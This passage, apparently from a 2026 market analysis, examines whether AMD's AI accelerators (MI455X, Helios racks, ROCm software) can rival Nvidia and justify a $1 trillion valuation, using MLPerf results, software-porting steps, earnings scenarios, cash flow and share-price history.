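The comparison also assumes that customers get the full MI455X. Shan and colleagues reported that most of Meta's orders are for a smaller version with half the computing chiplets and half the memory stacks, and each stack holds less. By their description, it would have about 144 gigabytes of memory, a third of the standard chip's and half of Rubin's. Meta's engineers chose it for recommendation systems, which select posts and ads and need more CPU work for each accelerator. It is much less suited to large language models, and SemiAnalysis expected Meta's AI lab to prefer Rubin. Meta was reconsidering its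 plans, so it may yet buy more of the standard version. If it doesn't, Meta, AMD's second 6-gigawatt customer, will get little benefit from the chip's biggest advantage.

SemiAnalysis was also worried about manufacturing. Signals between the accelerators and switches weaken so much that up to 85% of the links need an extra chip to restore them, which adds more than 550 chips to each rack. Nvidia's rack needs none. Helios trays also contain the kind of internal cables that caused trouble in Nvidia's previous racks, and Nvidia has since designed them out. AMD shipped its first racks on schedule two months later, but SemiAnalysis was concerned with how quickly production would grow.

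### How do AMD's chips perform in independent tests?

The best-known public tests are MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the same models under common rules, and other participants can review the results. Companies choose which tests to enter, though, so a missing result may mean that a chip did badly or that nobody had time to prepare an entry.

In the offline test, the system has all the questions from the start and works through them as fast as it can. In the server test, questions arrive at irregular times and the system must answer within a time limit. The interactive test has a stricter time limit. The results below are from 2026.

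| Round | Model | AMD's chips | Nvidia's chips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference v6.0, April | Llama 2 70B | MI355X, 4-bit | B300 | AMD reached 92% of Nvidia's speed offline, 93% in server and 104% in interactive |
| Inference v6.1, September | Llama 2 70B | MI355X | GB200 | AMD was faster |
| Inference v6.1, September | GPT-OSS 120B | – | GB300, groups of 8 and 72 | Nvidia led both groups |
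| Inference v6.1, September | DeepSeek-R1 | 512 MI355X | 288 GB300 or GB200 | AMD had the highest total, offline and in server |

The April comparison comes from StorageReview, and Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) gives the number format. The September results come from HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). All of AMD's results are for the older MI355X. The B300, GB200 and GB300 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came before Rubin.

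AMD does best on Llama 2 70B, an old model by AI standards. At 4 bits per weight, the model needs only about 35 gigabytes of memory, so it fits easily on one accelerator and hardly tests the links between chips. GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek-R1 are mixture-of-experts models, which are closer to what AI companies now run.

AMD's win on DeepSeek-R1 is less impressive than it looks because its cluster had 78% more chips than Nvidia's. In April, according to StorageReview, 288 Nvidia chips produced 2.49 million tokens a second offline, or about 8,660 each. To beat that total, AMD's 512 chips needed to average only about 4,870 each, 44% less. The result does show that AMD can make hundreds of chips work together, which was in doubt a few years ago. AMD had said in April that systems of 11 servers kept 93% to 98% of the speed that perfect scaling would give, according to The Decoder.

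Other companies can reproduce AMD's numbers. Nine partners submitted April results on its hardware, all within 4% of AMD's own. The Decoder noted that AMD also quoted some higher scores, measured after the deadline, that MLCommons had not verified.

Nvidia's Vera Rubin entered the inference tests in September, when 72 of its accelerators were 95% faster than the GB300. AMD's available chip was therefore competing in that round with Nvidia's previous generation, while Nvidia already had results for the next one.

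The only reported result for the MI455X comes from Hart (2026), who wrote in late November in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar* that the chip had produced 21,333 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 in MLPerf's offline test, up to 30% more than Vera Rubin. A lead of that size is believable. If a Rubin is 95% faster than Nvidia's April figure of 8,660, it produces about 16,900 tokens a second, and AMD's number would be 26% higher. But Hart attributes the result to AMD and dates it to November, when MLCommons published training and agent benchmarks but no new inference round. Hart also describes Vera Rubin as still on its way, although Nvidia was already shipping it. Until MLCommons lists the result, it is better treated as another claim by AMD.

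Nvidia is further ahead in training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, reports that Nvidia had the fastest result in every test of the November training round and was the only company to enter every test. Its new Vera Rubin rack trained models up to twice as fast as the previous generation. Nvidia also entered the first round of MLPerf Endpoints, a benchmark that includes long agent conversations, and reported more than 10 times as much agent work per watt as before. These are Nvidia's descriptions of official results, and the largest gains probably come from the tests that suit the new rack best.

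### Why does software matter so much?

An accelerator's performance depends on its software as well as its hardware, because small differences in the instructions can leave much of the chip idle. Nvidia raised some of its MLPerf inference results by as much as 60% between April and September through software alone, a gain several times the hardware advantage AMD claims for Helios.

Nvidia has developed CUDA since 2006, and programmers have written an enormous amount of code for it. To move an AI program to AMD's ROCm, a developer typically has to do the following:

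1. Run the model in AMD's version of a common framework. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, which lets them ask for an operation such as multiplying two tables without saying how the chip should do it. Code that uses only these standard operations often runs on AMD's chips with few changes.
2. Translate the custom kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on the accelerator itself, and AI companies write their own when the standard ones are too slow. AMD's programming language HIP closely resembles CUDA, so an automatic tool can make many of the changes, such as turning the command "cudaMalloc" into "hipMalloc".
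3. Replace Nvidia's libraries. For example, a program that uses Nvidia's NCCL to move data between accelerators has to use AMD's equivalent.
4. Tune the program. A kernel that divides its work to fit one chip's memory and arithmetic units may run correctly on another but much more slowly.
5. Test it. The answers have to be accurate enough, and the program has to stay fast and stable with many users.

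The second and fourth steps are usually the hardest, but a change in the MI455X should make both easier. Accelerators run threads in groups that execute instructions together. Nvidia's chips use groups of 32, and many CUDA kernels depend on that number. AMD's earlier Instinct chips used groups of 64, but the MI455X uses 32. Shan and colleagues call its instruction set a clone of the one in an earlier Nvidia generation.

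Kernels tuned for the MI355X don't carry over well to AMD's new chips. AMD now has to maintain and test separate versions for its old and new chips, while Nvidia's Rubin is very similar to Blackwell. A customer that spent 2025 tuning code for AMD may have to redo some of that work.

Developers can also avoid part of the problem by writing kernels in a language that works on both companies' chips. OpenAI created one, called Triton, and is working with AMD to run its models efficiently on the MI455X.

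### What has improved, and what do users still report?

According to Shan and colleagues, Microsoft stopped buying AMD's Instinct chips after the MI300X because of poor software and unreliable memory, and skipped the next two products. Microsoft's order for Helios is therefore good evidence that it thinks AMD has improved.

SemiAnalysis has also changed its mind. In its first article on AMD's software, it gave the company no chance of catching up with Nvidia in accelerators. By July 2026 it saw "a great chance of success" if AMD solved its manufacturing problems and gave its programmers enough computers. The firm has seen ROCm's faults and fixes firsthand because it uses the software every day, and it says it reports more bugs than any other user.

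In July, AMD introduced ROCm.ai, a set of tools that help AI coding agents write and tune programs for its chips. The company says the new software makes inference 3.3 times as fast on average as the previous major version, ROCm 7, on the same hardware, and training 2.4 times as fast. If typical users see similar gains, ROCm 7 was delivering less than half of the performance the chips were capable of. AMD now releases a new version every six weeks.

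Software testing remains a weak point for AMD. AI software changes daily, and a change that works on Nvidia's chips can break something on AMD's. The best protection is an automatic test that blocks a change if it fails. For vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models, AMD had aimed to have at least 90% as many of these blocking tests as Nvidia by its July event. It missed the goal after managers moved computers away from the vLLM team. AMD had also planned to have nightly public tests on the MI455X by then, but SemiAnalysis heard that they had been delayed until October.

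The underlying problem is that AMD's programmers have too few of its accelerators to work with. AMD was adding 2,000 in July and planned another 6,000 later in the year, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it would still have less than a tenth of Nvidia's stable capacity for internal development. AMD sold about 159,000 accelerators in the second quarter, so it could supply its engineers by giving up a small part of one quarter's sales. Its managers keep putting customers first, which is understandable in a shortage.

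These problems matter less to AMD's largest buyers, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have engineers who can repair or rewrite the software. StorageReview thinks ordinary companies that want a system to work immediately will mostly stay with Nvidia for now. That would keep AMD largely out of a growing market. Nvidia's sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and enterprises nearly tripled over the year to $47.5 billion in the autumn quarter, while its sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%, to $60.1 billion.

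Nvidia may also gain influence over software that AMD needs. In November it disclosed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, whose website and code libraries many developers use to share and run open models. AMD lists Hugging Face among the software that already works on the MI455X. Nvidia would have reasons to keep Hugging Face working with every chip, since developers could otherwise leave, but AMD would depend on its main competitor for that support.

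### Do AI coding agents make the move cheaper?

AI coding tools almost certainly reduce the work of programming AMD's chips. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, used Claude to get the company's model running on them in a weekend. Brown described the work publicly, so the story doesn't rest on AMD's word alone. But he is not a typical customer, and Anthropic was announcing a large deal with AMD at the time.

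One advantage for AMD is that most of its compiler and kernels are open, so an AI agent can read the code, find out why something is slow and change it. Hyperloom, one of the ROCm.ai tools, does this without a person involved. It measures where a model spends its time, adjusts settings, rewrites kernels and checks that the results are still correct. In a live demonstration, it made the model MiniMax M3 38% faster.

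However, agents have to run their code on real accelerators to see whether it works. A programmer who used to need a couple of servers can now have dozens of agents waiting for servers. Agents therefore shift some of the cost from engineers to hardware, which AMD's software teams lack.

Nvidia's programmers also have agents, and they have many more chips to test on. If agents mostly help programmers reach a chip's full speed, both companies gain, and AMD gains more only because its programs are further from that speed. If agents make it easy to move programs between chips, CUDA becomes less of a reason to buy Nvidia, and customers will choose mainly by price, performance and availability.

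### Is AMD Nvidia's closest rival?

AMD is second to Nvidia among companies that sell general-purpose AI accelerators to any buyer. Intel's GPU entries in the 2026 inference rounds were workstation cards, and no GPU maker besides Nvidia and AMD has orders measured in gigawatts. AMD's position is different if the comparison includes chips that cloud companies design for their own data centers.

Google has designed its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) for more than a decade and rents them through its cloud. Amazon also designs its own chip, Trainium, and rents it through its cloud. Broadcom helps Google and other companies turn their designs into working chips and also sells networking equipment for AI.

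Broadcom reported about $20 billion of AI revenue for its fiscal year 2025, which ended that November, while AMD's data center GPUs brought in about $7 billion in 2025. Broadcom's figure includes networking, and the comparison is a year old, but AMD clearly did not rank second behind Nvidia then. If AMD reaches $40 billion in 2027, that will be double Broadcom's 2025 figure, but Broadcom will probably have grown a great deal by then too.

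Computing capacity is a better measure of Google's and Amazon's chips than revenue, because a company doesn't record a sale when it installs its own chips in its own data centers. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's TPUs and expected them to supply well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. AMD's fourth-quarter AI revenue would pay for at most 0.4 to 0.7 gigawatts of Helios racks. If Anthropic's plan went ahead on time, Google added more TPU capacity for Anthropic alone in 2026 than AMD supplied in Helios racks to all its customers.

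Amazon said the same month that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a single project for Anthropic. Each Trainium2 has only about a quarter of the MI355X's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the whole project had roughly the peak speed of 130,000 MI355X chips. AMD shipped 159,000 accelerators in the second quarter of 2026, a little more than that. Amazon has more Trainium chips elsewhere, so the two companies may be fairly close.

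Google's chips can also compete on speed. Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that Google kept pace with Nvidia in the November training round, where Nvidia ran tests on as many as 10,240 GPUs. Google did not take part in the April inference round, according to taekim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

Google is probably closer to Nvidia than AMD is in total computing capacity, at least until AMD delivers several gigawatts of its Helios racks. AMD is the closer rival for customers that want to own their accelerators, install them in their own data centers and run software written for GPUs. Google still offers Nvidia's racks in its cloud because many customers ask for them.

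Broadcom helps AMD's customers design alternatives to AMD's chips, but it also supplies AMD. It makes the 12 switches in each Helios rack and the hundreds of chips that restore the signals between them. SemiAnalysis wrote in July that no other independent supplier was shipping a fast enough switch. AMD therefore depends on Broadcom for switches, while Nvidia makes its own.

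## What would AMD have to earn to justify $1 trillion?

On September 21, investors paid $613.31 for an AMD share that analysts expected to earn about $15 over the next 12 months, or about 41 times expected earnings. Nvidia's shares cost only 16.3 times expected earnings. At Nvidia's ratio, an AMD share would have been worth:

$14.96 × 16.3 = about $244

That would value the whole company at about $400 billion. To be worth $1 trillion at Nvidia's ratio, AMD would need a yearly profit of about $61 billion. Blackwood reported that AMD earned an adjusted $3.47 billion in the third quarter, a pace of about $14 billion a year, so its profit would have to more than quadruple.

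### Why would investors pay 41 times earnings?

Suppose two companies each earn $10 a share this year. The first will earn $10 every year, and investors pay $150 for a share, or 15 times earnings. The second will earn $20 a share from next year on. At 15 times earnings, its shares should cost $300 in a year, so they are worth nearly that much now, or almost 30 times this year's earnings. The second company's shares are no worse a deal, even though their price is almost twice as high relative to this year's earnings.

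The table shows how fast AMD's earnings would have to rise from $15 a share for its price-to-earnings ratio to fall to 16.3, to match Nvidia's. In the middle column, the share price stays at $613.31, so shareholders gain nothing. In the last column, the price rises 10% a year, a fairly ordinary return to expect from shares.

| Time to reach Nvidia's ratio | Earnings growth per year, price unchanged | Earnings growth per year, price up 10% a year |
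|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 59% | 74% |
| 3 years | 36% | 50% |
| 5 years | 20% | 32% |

AMD's adjusted earnings per share grew 74% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it was already growing fast enough, but keeping that up is harder. Three years of 50% growth would take earnings from $15 to about $50 a share, compared with $4.17 in 2025.

Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio is a debatable benchmark for AMD. Nvidia's data center revenue was growing faster than AMD's, so its ratio of 16.3 suggests that investors doubted the growth would last. If they feared a fall in AI spending, they should have worried about AMD's AI sales too. Someone who paid 41 times earnings for AMD while Nvidia traded at 16.3 was betting that AMD would take business from competitors, not just that AI would keep growing.

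That bet has some logic, because AMD's AI revenue was about 3% of the combined total for AMD and Nvidia in the spring, so it could grow several times over even if the market didn't grow. Nvidia has much less room to gain share, and its gross margin of about 75% could fall a long way. AMD's ten-year average price-to-earnings ratio of 44 is a poor guide because very small profits in some of those years inflated it.

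### What could AMD earn in 2027?

AMD forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, give or take 3%. Analysts had expected $16.2 billion, according to Dina. The first two quarters' revenue in AMD (2026), the August results, and the third quarter's $13.377 billion complete the year:

$10.253 billion + $11.536 billion + $13.377 billion + $17 billion = about $52.2 billion

That is 51% more than in 2025, when revenue was $34.6 billion. AMD's forecast of more than 80% growth would bring revenue to at least $94 billion in 2027. If about $75 billion of that comes from data centers, the other businesses would bring in about $19 billion, roughly the same as in 2026. They could easily bring in less because the PC market is shrinking.

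Profit is harder to estimate because AMD gave no margin for 2027. The table uses operating margins of 25%, 30% and 35%, compared with AMD's adjusted operating margin of 29% in the third quarter. All three cases assume that AMD spends 20% of revenue, or about $19 billion, on research, sales and administration. That is about 30% more than its third-quarter pace, which is close to how fast these costs have been growing. The tax rate is 13%, which Sharma gives in AMD's third-quarter guidance.

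The first row shows the gross margin AMD would need on about $40 billion of AI sales if everything else earned a 58% gross margin. The 58% figure is about what the second-quarter results imply if accelerators earned a 50% gross margin.

| 2027, on revenue of $94 billion | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin on AI systems | 27% | 39% | 51% |
| Gross margin for the whole company | 45% | 50% | 55% |
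| Operating margin | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| Operating profit | $23.5 billion | $28.2 billion | $32.9 billion |
| Profit after tax | $20.4 billion | $24.5 billion | $28.6 billion |
| Earnings per share, 1.66 billion shares | $12.32 | $14.78 | $17.24 |
| Earnings per share with all 320 million warrant shares | $10.33 | $12.39 | $14.46 |

The last row is too pessimistic for 2027, because OpenAI and Meta can't get all their shares until AMD has delivered 12 gigawatts of chips. That row matters more for later years.

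AMD's guidance points toward the high case. Eastmoney reported that AMD expected an adjusted gross margin of about 55% in the fourth quarter, only one point lower than in the third, even though AI sales would overtake server CPU sales. If AI brings in $6 billion to $7 billion that quarter and the other businesses keep their 58% margin, AMD must expect a gross margin of about 50% on AI systems, which is good for the first full quarter of a new and complicated product. Each point of operating margin is worth about 49 cents a share in 2027, so AMD would earn about $15.80 a share that year if its other costs took 23% of revenue instead of 20%.

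The middle case is almost exactly the $15 that analysts already expected in September. Their forecast covered the 12 months to September 2027, which is earlier than calendar 2027 and presumably less profitable. So investors who bought at $613 had already paid for most of the growth that AMD announced six weeks later.

None of the three cases reaches AMD's own target. In November 2025 the company told investors that it aimed to earn more than $20 a share, on an adjusted basis, within three to five years. At a 35% operating margin, $20 a share requires about $109 billion of revenue, 16% more than the 2027 estimate, so AMD could reach that in 2028. Counting all the warrant shares, it would need about $130 billion.

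Meeting the target wouldn't be enough to justify the September price at Nvidia's ratio. A share that earns $20 would be worth $326.

### The optimistic case

Optimists expect AMD's markets to become very large. *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reported that AMD expected the data center accelerator market to grow more than 55% a year, to about $1.4 trillion by 2030. AMD also forecasts a server CPU market of about $220 billion that year.

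These forecasts make it possible to work out how much of the accelerator market AMD would need. At Nvidia's ratio, a 35% operating margin and a 13% tax rate, a $1 trillion company needs:

$1 trillion ÷ 16.3 = $61.3 billion of profit after tax

$61.3 billion ÷ 0.87 = $70.5 billion of operating profit

$70.5 billion ÷ 0.35 = about $201 billion of revenue

If AMD wins half of all server CPU revenue by 2030, as it aims to, and still gets $19 billion from its other businesses, accelerators and AI racks have to supply the rest of the required revenue. The second row of the table adds a 10% annual return for shareholders between September 2026 and the start of 2030, which raises the required valuation to about $1.37 trillion.

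| | Revenue needed in 2030 | Share of the accelerator market needed, on AMD's forecasts | Share needed if both markets are half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's value stays at $1 trillion | $201 billion | 5% | 18% |
| Shareholders earn 10% a year | $275 billion | 10% | 29% |

If AMD is right about the size of its markets, it could justify its September value with a tenth of the accelerator market, while remaining far behind Nvidia. If the markets reach only half the forecast size, AMD would need almost a third of the accelerator market, which would take a much bigger change in the industry. The size of the markets therefore matters at least as much as whether Helios is better than Nvidia's rack. The warrants could raise the profit AMD needs by about another 19%.

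AMD's market forecasts deserve some suspicion because the company benefits when investors believe them, but $1.4 trillion isn't absurd. By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's data center business alone was selling at a pace of $430 billion a year. If those sales grew 34% a year for four years, they would reach $1.4 trillion, without counting chips from AMD, Google or anyone else.

The best evidence for the optimists is that AMD's recent forecasts have often been too low. Third-quarter revenue and server growth both exceeded its August forecasts, and in November it raised its forecast for 2027 server growth from more than 70% to about 100%. According to Eastmoney's translation, Su said AMD raised the forecast because customers had expanded their plans and the company had secured more supply.

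AMD also has unusually specific plans for its accelerators, including which data centers will receive them in 2027. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* that Su went to Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and that she said afterward that AMD would substantially increase its supply in the coming year.

CPUs make the optimistic case less dependent on Helios. AMD's share of server CPUs was still rising in the autumn, and doubling the roughly $17.5 billion of server sales expected for 2026 would bring them to $35 billion a year. But AMD's successful forecasts all come from a period of shortage, when nearly any company that could make more chips could sell them.

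### The skeptical case

AMD could sell plenty of racks but earn too little on them, because memory is expensive and Nvidia can afford to cut its prices. In the 2027 estimate, a 51% margin on AI systems rather than 27% is worth almost $5 a share. The evidence for this risk is weak so far, because the fourth-quarter guidance implies a margin of about 50%, though that guidance covers a time when customers will take every rack they can get.

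A more serious problem is AMD's dependence on a few large buyers, especially OpenAI and Anthropic, which need outside money. Wheatley noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn. A successful sale would make Anthropic's order from AMD safer, but if it goes badly, AMD could lose some of the sales and some of its investment in Anthropic.

A general slowdown in AI spending would hurt most of all. Suppose that AMD's AI revenue in 2027 is $20 billion instead of $40 billion, with a gross margin of 50% either way, and AMD doesn't cut its other costs:

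| | AI revenue of $40 billion | AI revenue of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $94 billion | $74 billion |
| Gross profit | $51.3 billion | $41.3 billion |
| Other costs | $18.8 billion | $18.8 billion |
| Operating profit | $32.5 billion | $22.5 billion |
| Earnings per share | about $17 | about $12 |

Revenue falls by 21%, but earnings fall by 31% because AMD's engineering costs stay the same however many racks it sells. Earnings of $12 a share would still be nearly three times the 2025 figure, but investors would hardly pay 41 times earnings for a company whose main source of growth had just halved. At 25 times earnings, the share price would be $300. A slowdown would probably also reduce CPU orders, but the example doesn't include that reduction.

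Skeptics can't yet point to a slowdown in AMD's own sales. Their best evidence is that AI companies' spending still depends on investors' confidence, which was unsteady in the last months of 2026. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) connected the market's fall on December 4 to doubts about whether AI companies can earn enough to pay for their equipment. OpenAI and Anthropic need investors' money whether or not those doubts are justified.

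### Why did AMD's cash flow fall?

In May, AMD reported record free cash flow for the first quarter. Free cash flow fell from $1.6 billion in the second quarter to $554 million in the third, even though adjusted profit rose by about 25% over the same period.

Most of the difference comes from timing. AMD has to pay for wafers, memory and packaging months before it sells the finished product. Until then, the parts count as inventory, which is an asset, so buying them uses up cash without reducing profit. Inventory rose by about $3 billion in the third quarter. Adding that back to free cash flow gives:

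$0.55 billion + $3 billion = about $3.5 billion

That is almost exactly AMD's adjusted profit of $3.47 billion. The match is partly a coincidence because other items also affected cash flow, but inventory alone is large enough to explain the gap.

Rising inventory can be a sign that products aren't selling, so it helps to compare it with the cost of the next quarter's sales. At the end of June, AMD had $8.5 billion of inventory, 1.4 times the roughly $5.9 billion cost of the products it sold in the third quarter. At the end of September it had $11.5 billion, 1.5 times the roughly $7.7 billion that fourth-quarter sales would cost if revenue is $17 billion and gross margin is 55%. Inventory therefore grew only slightly faster than the sales AMD expects. If fourth-quarter revenue falls well short of $17 billion, this inventory will look too large.

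Fast growth will keep using cash even if everything goes to plan. In the middle case for 2027, AMD's cost of sales would average about $11.8 billion a quarter. Inventory of 1.5 times that would be $17.6 billion, or $6 billion more than in September. Capital spending is rising too, and after the August results analysts raised their 2026 forecast for it by 84%, according to Sharma.

AMD had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so one quarter of low cash flow didn't force it to borrow. But that quarter's $554 million would cover only about half of its investment in Meta. AMD may eventually have to borrow or sell shares if its inventory keeps growing this fast while it funds its customers.

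### What happened to the share price after September 21?

AMD's shares kept rising for another two weeks. EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026) gives a record of about $658.52 on October 6, which valued the company at almost $1.1 trillion. The table compares later prices with the September 21 price. Its last column divides each price by the earnings of $14.96 a share that analysts were forecasting in September, which shows how much investors paid for each dollar of the same forecast earnings.

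| Date | AMD price | Change from $613.31 | Price divided by $14.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 21 | $613.31 | – | 41 |
| October 6, record high | about $658.52 | +7% | 44 |
| November 2 | $466.84 | −24% | 31 |
| November 3, before the results | $484.50 | −21% | 32 |
| November 12, day's high | $594.00 | −3% | 40 |
| Lowest price in November | $370.40 | −40% | 25 |
| December 1 | $463.70 | −24% | 31 |
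| December 4, mid-morning | $448.31 | −27% | 30 |

Bad news from Intel caused much of the fall in AMD's shares before the November results. On October 30, Intel's shares lost more than 30% after it gave a weak forecast and investors questioned whether it could meet demand, Wheatley reported. AMD's shares lost 10.9% the same day and 7.5% on the next trading day, according to EconoTimes. Good news from Intel had lifted AMD's shares in April, so the drop isn't surprising, though Intel's trouble making enough chips could just as well have helped AMD.

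AMD reported adjusted earnings of $2.09 a share on November 3, above analysts' forecast of $1.95, and its shares rose more than 5% in late trading. Chip stocks then sold off across the industry. *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound* (Moadel, 2026) called the sell-off the worst since 2020 and linked it to political fears. AMD recovered 8% on November 6 and reached $594 on November 12.

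AMD didn't hold that valuation through the end of the day. Its shares closed on November 12 at $535.83, down 8.45%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *AI Hardware Stocks Sold Off Hard on November 13, 2026* (2026) reports no company news behind the drop and points to changing views about AI spending, since shares of server and optical equipment makers also fell.

AMD's stock kept swinging in December. It rose 8.4% on December 1 (21世纪经济报道, *美股AI芯片板块普遍上涨，超威半导体涨8.40%*, 2026) and another 7.1% on December 3, when the chip index rose 3.9% and Nvidia fell slightly (楚楚, *道指终结七连阳，AMD涨7.14%*, 2026). The next morning AMD was down almost 9%, and Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron were each down nearly 8% (EconoTimes, *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4*, 2026). AMD was then worth about $740 billion.

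Lower expected profits can't easily explain the fall since September. AMD had beaten third-quarter forecasts, given a fourth-quarter forecast above analysts' estimates and raised its 2027 outlook. By December, analysts therefore probably expected profits of more than $14.96 a share, which would make the real ratio lower than the 30 in the table. Investors were paying much less for each dollar of expected profit, and interest rates may be part of the reason. The 10-year Treasury yield was about 5.07% on December 3, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates again the following week.

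This outcome supports the skeptics' view that good results alone couldn't hold AMD's value above $1 trillion. It is weak evidence for or against their main argument, that AMD's profits will disappoint, because most of the disputed profits would come in 2027 or later. At a price of $448.31, AMD would need to earn about $27.50 a share to match Nvidia's September price-to-earnings ratio, compared with about $37.60 at the price that first made it a $1 trillion company.
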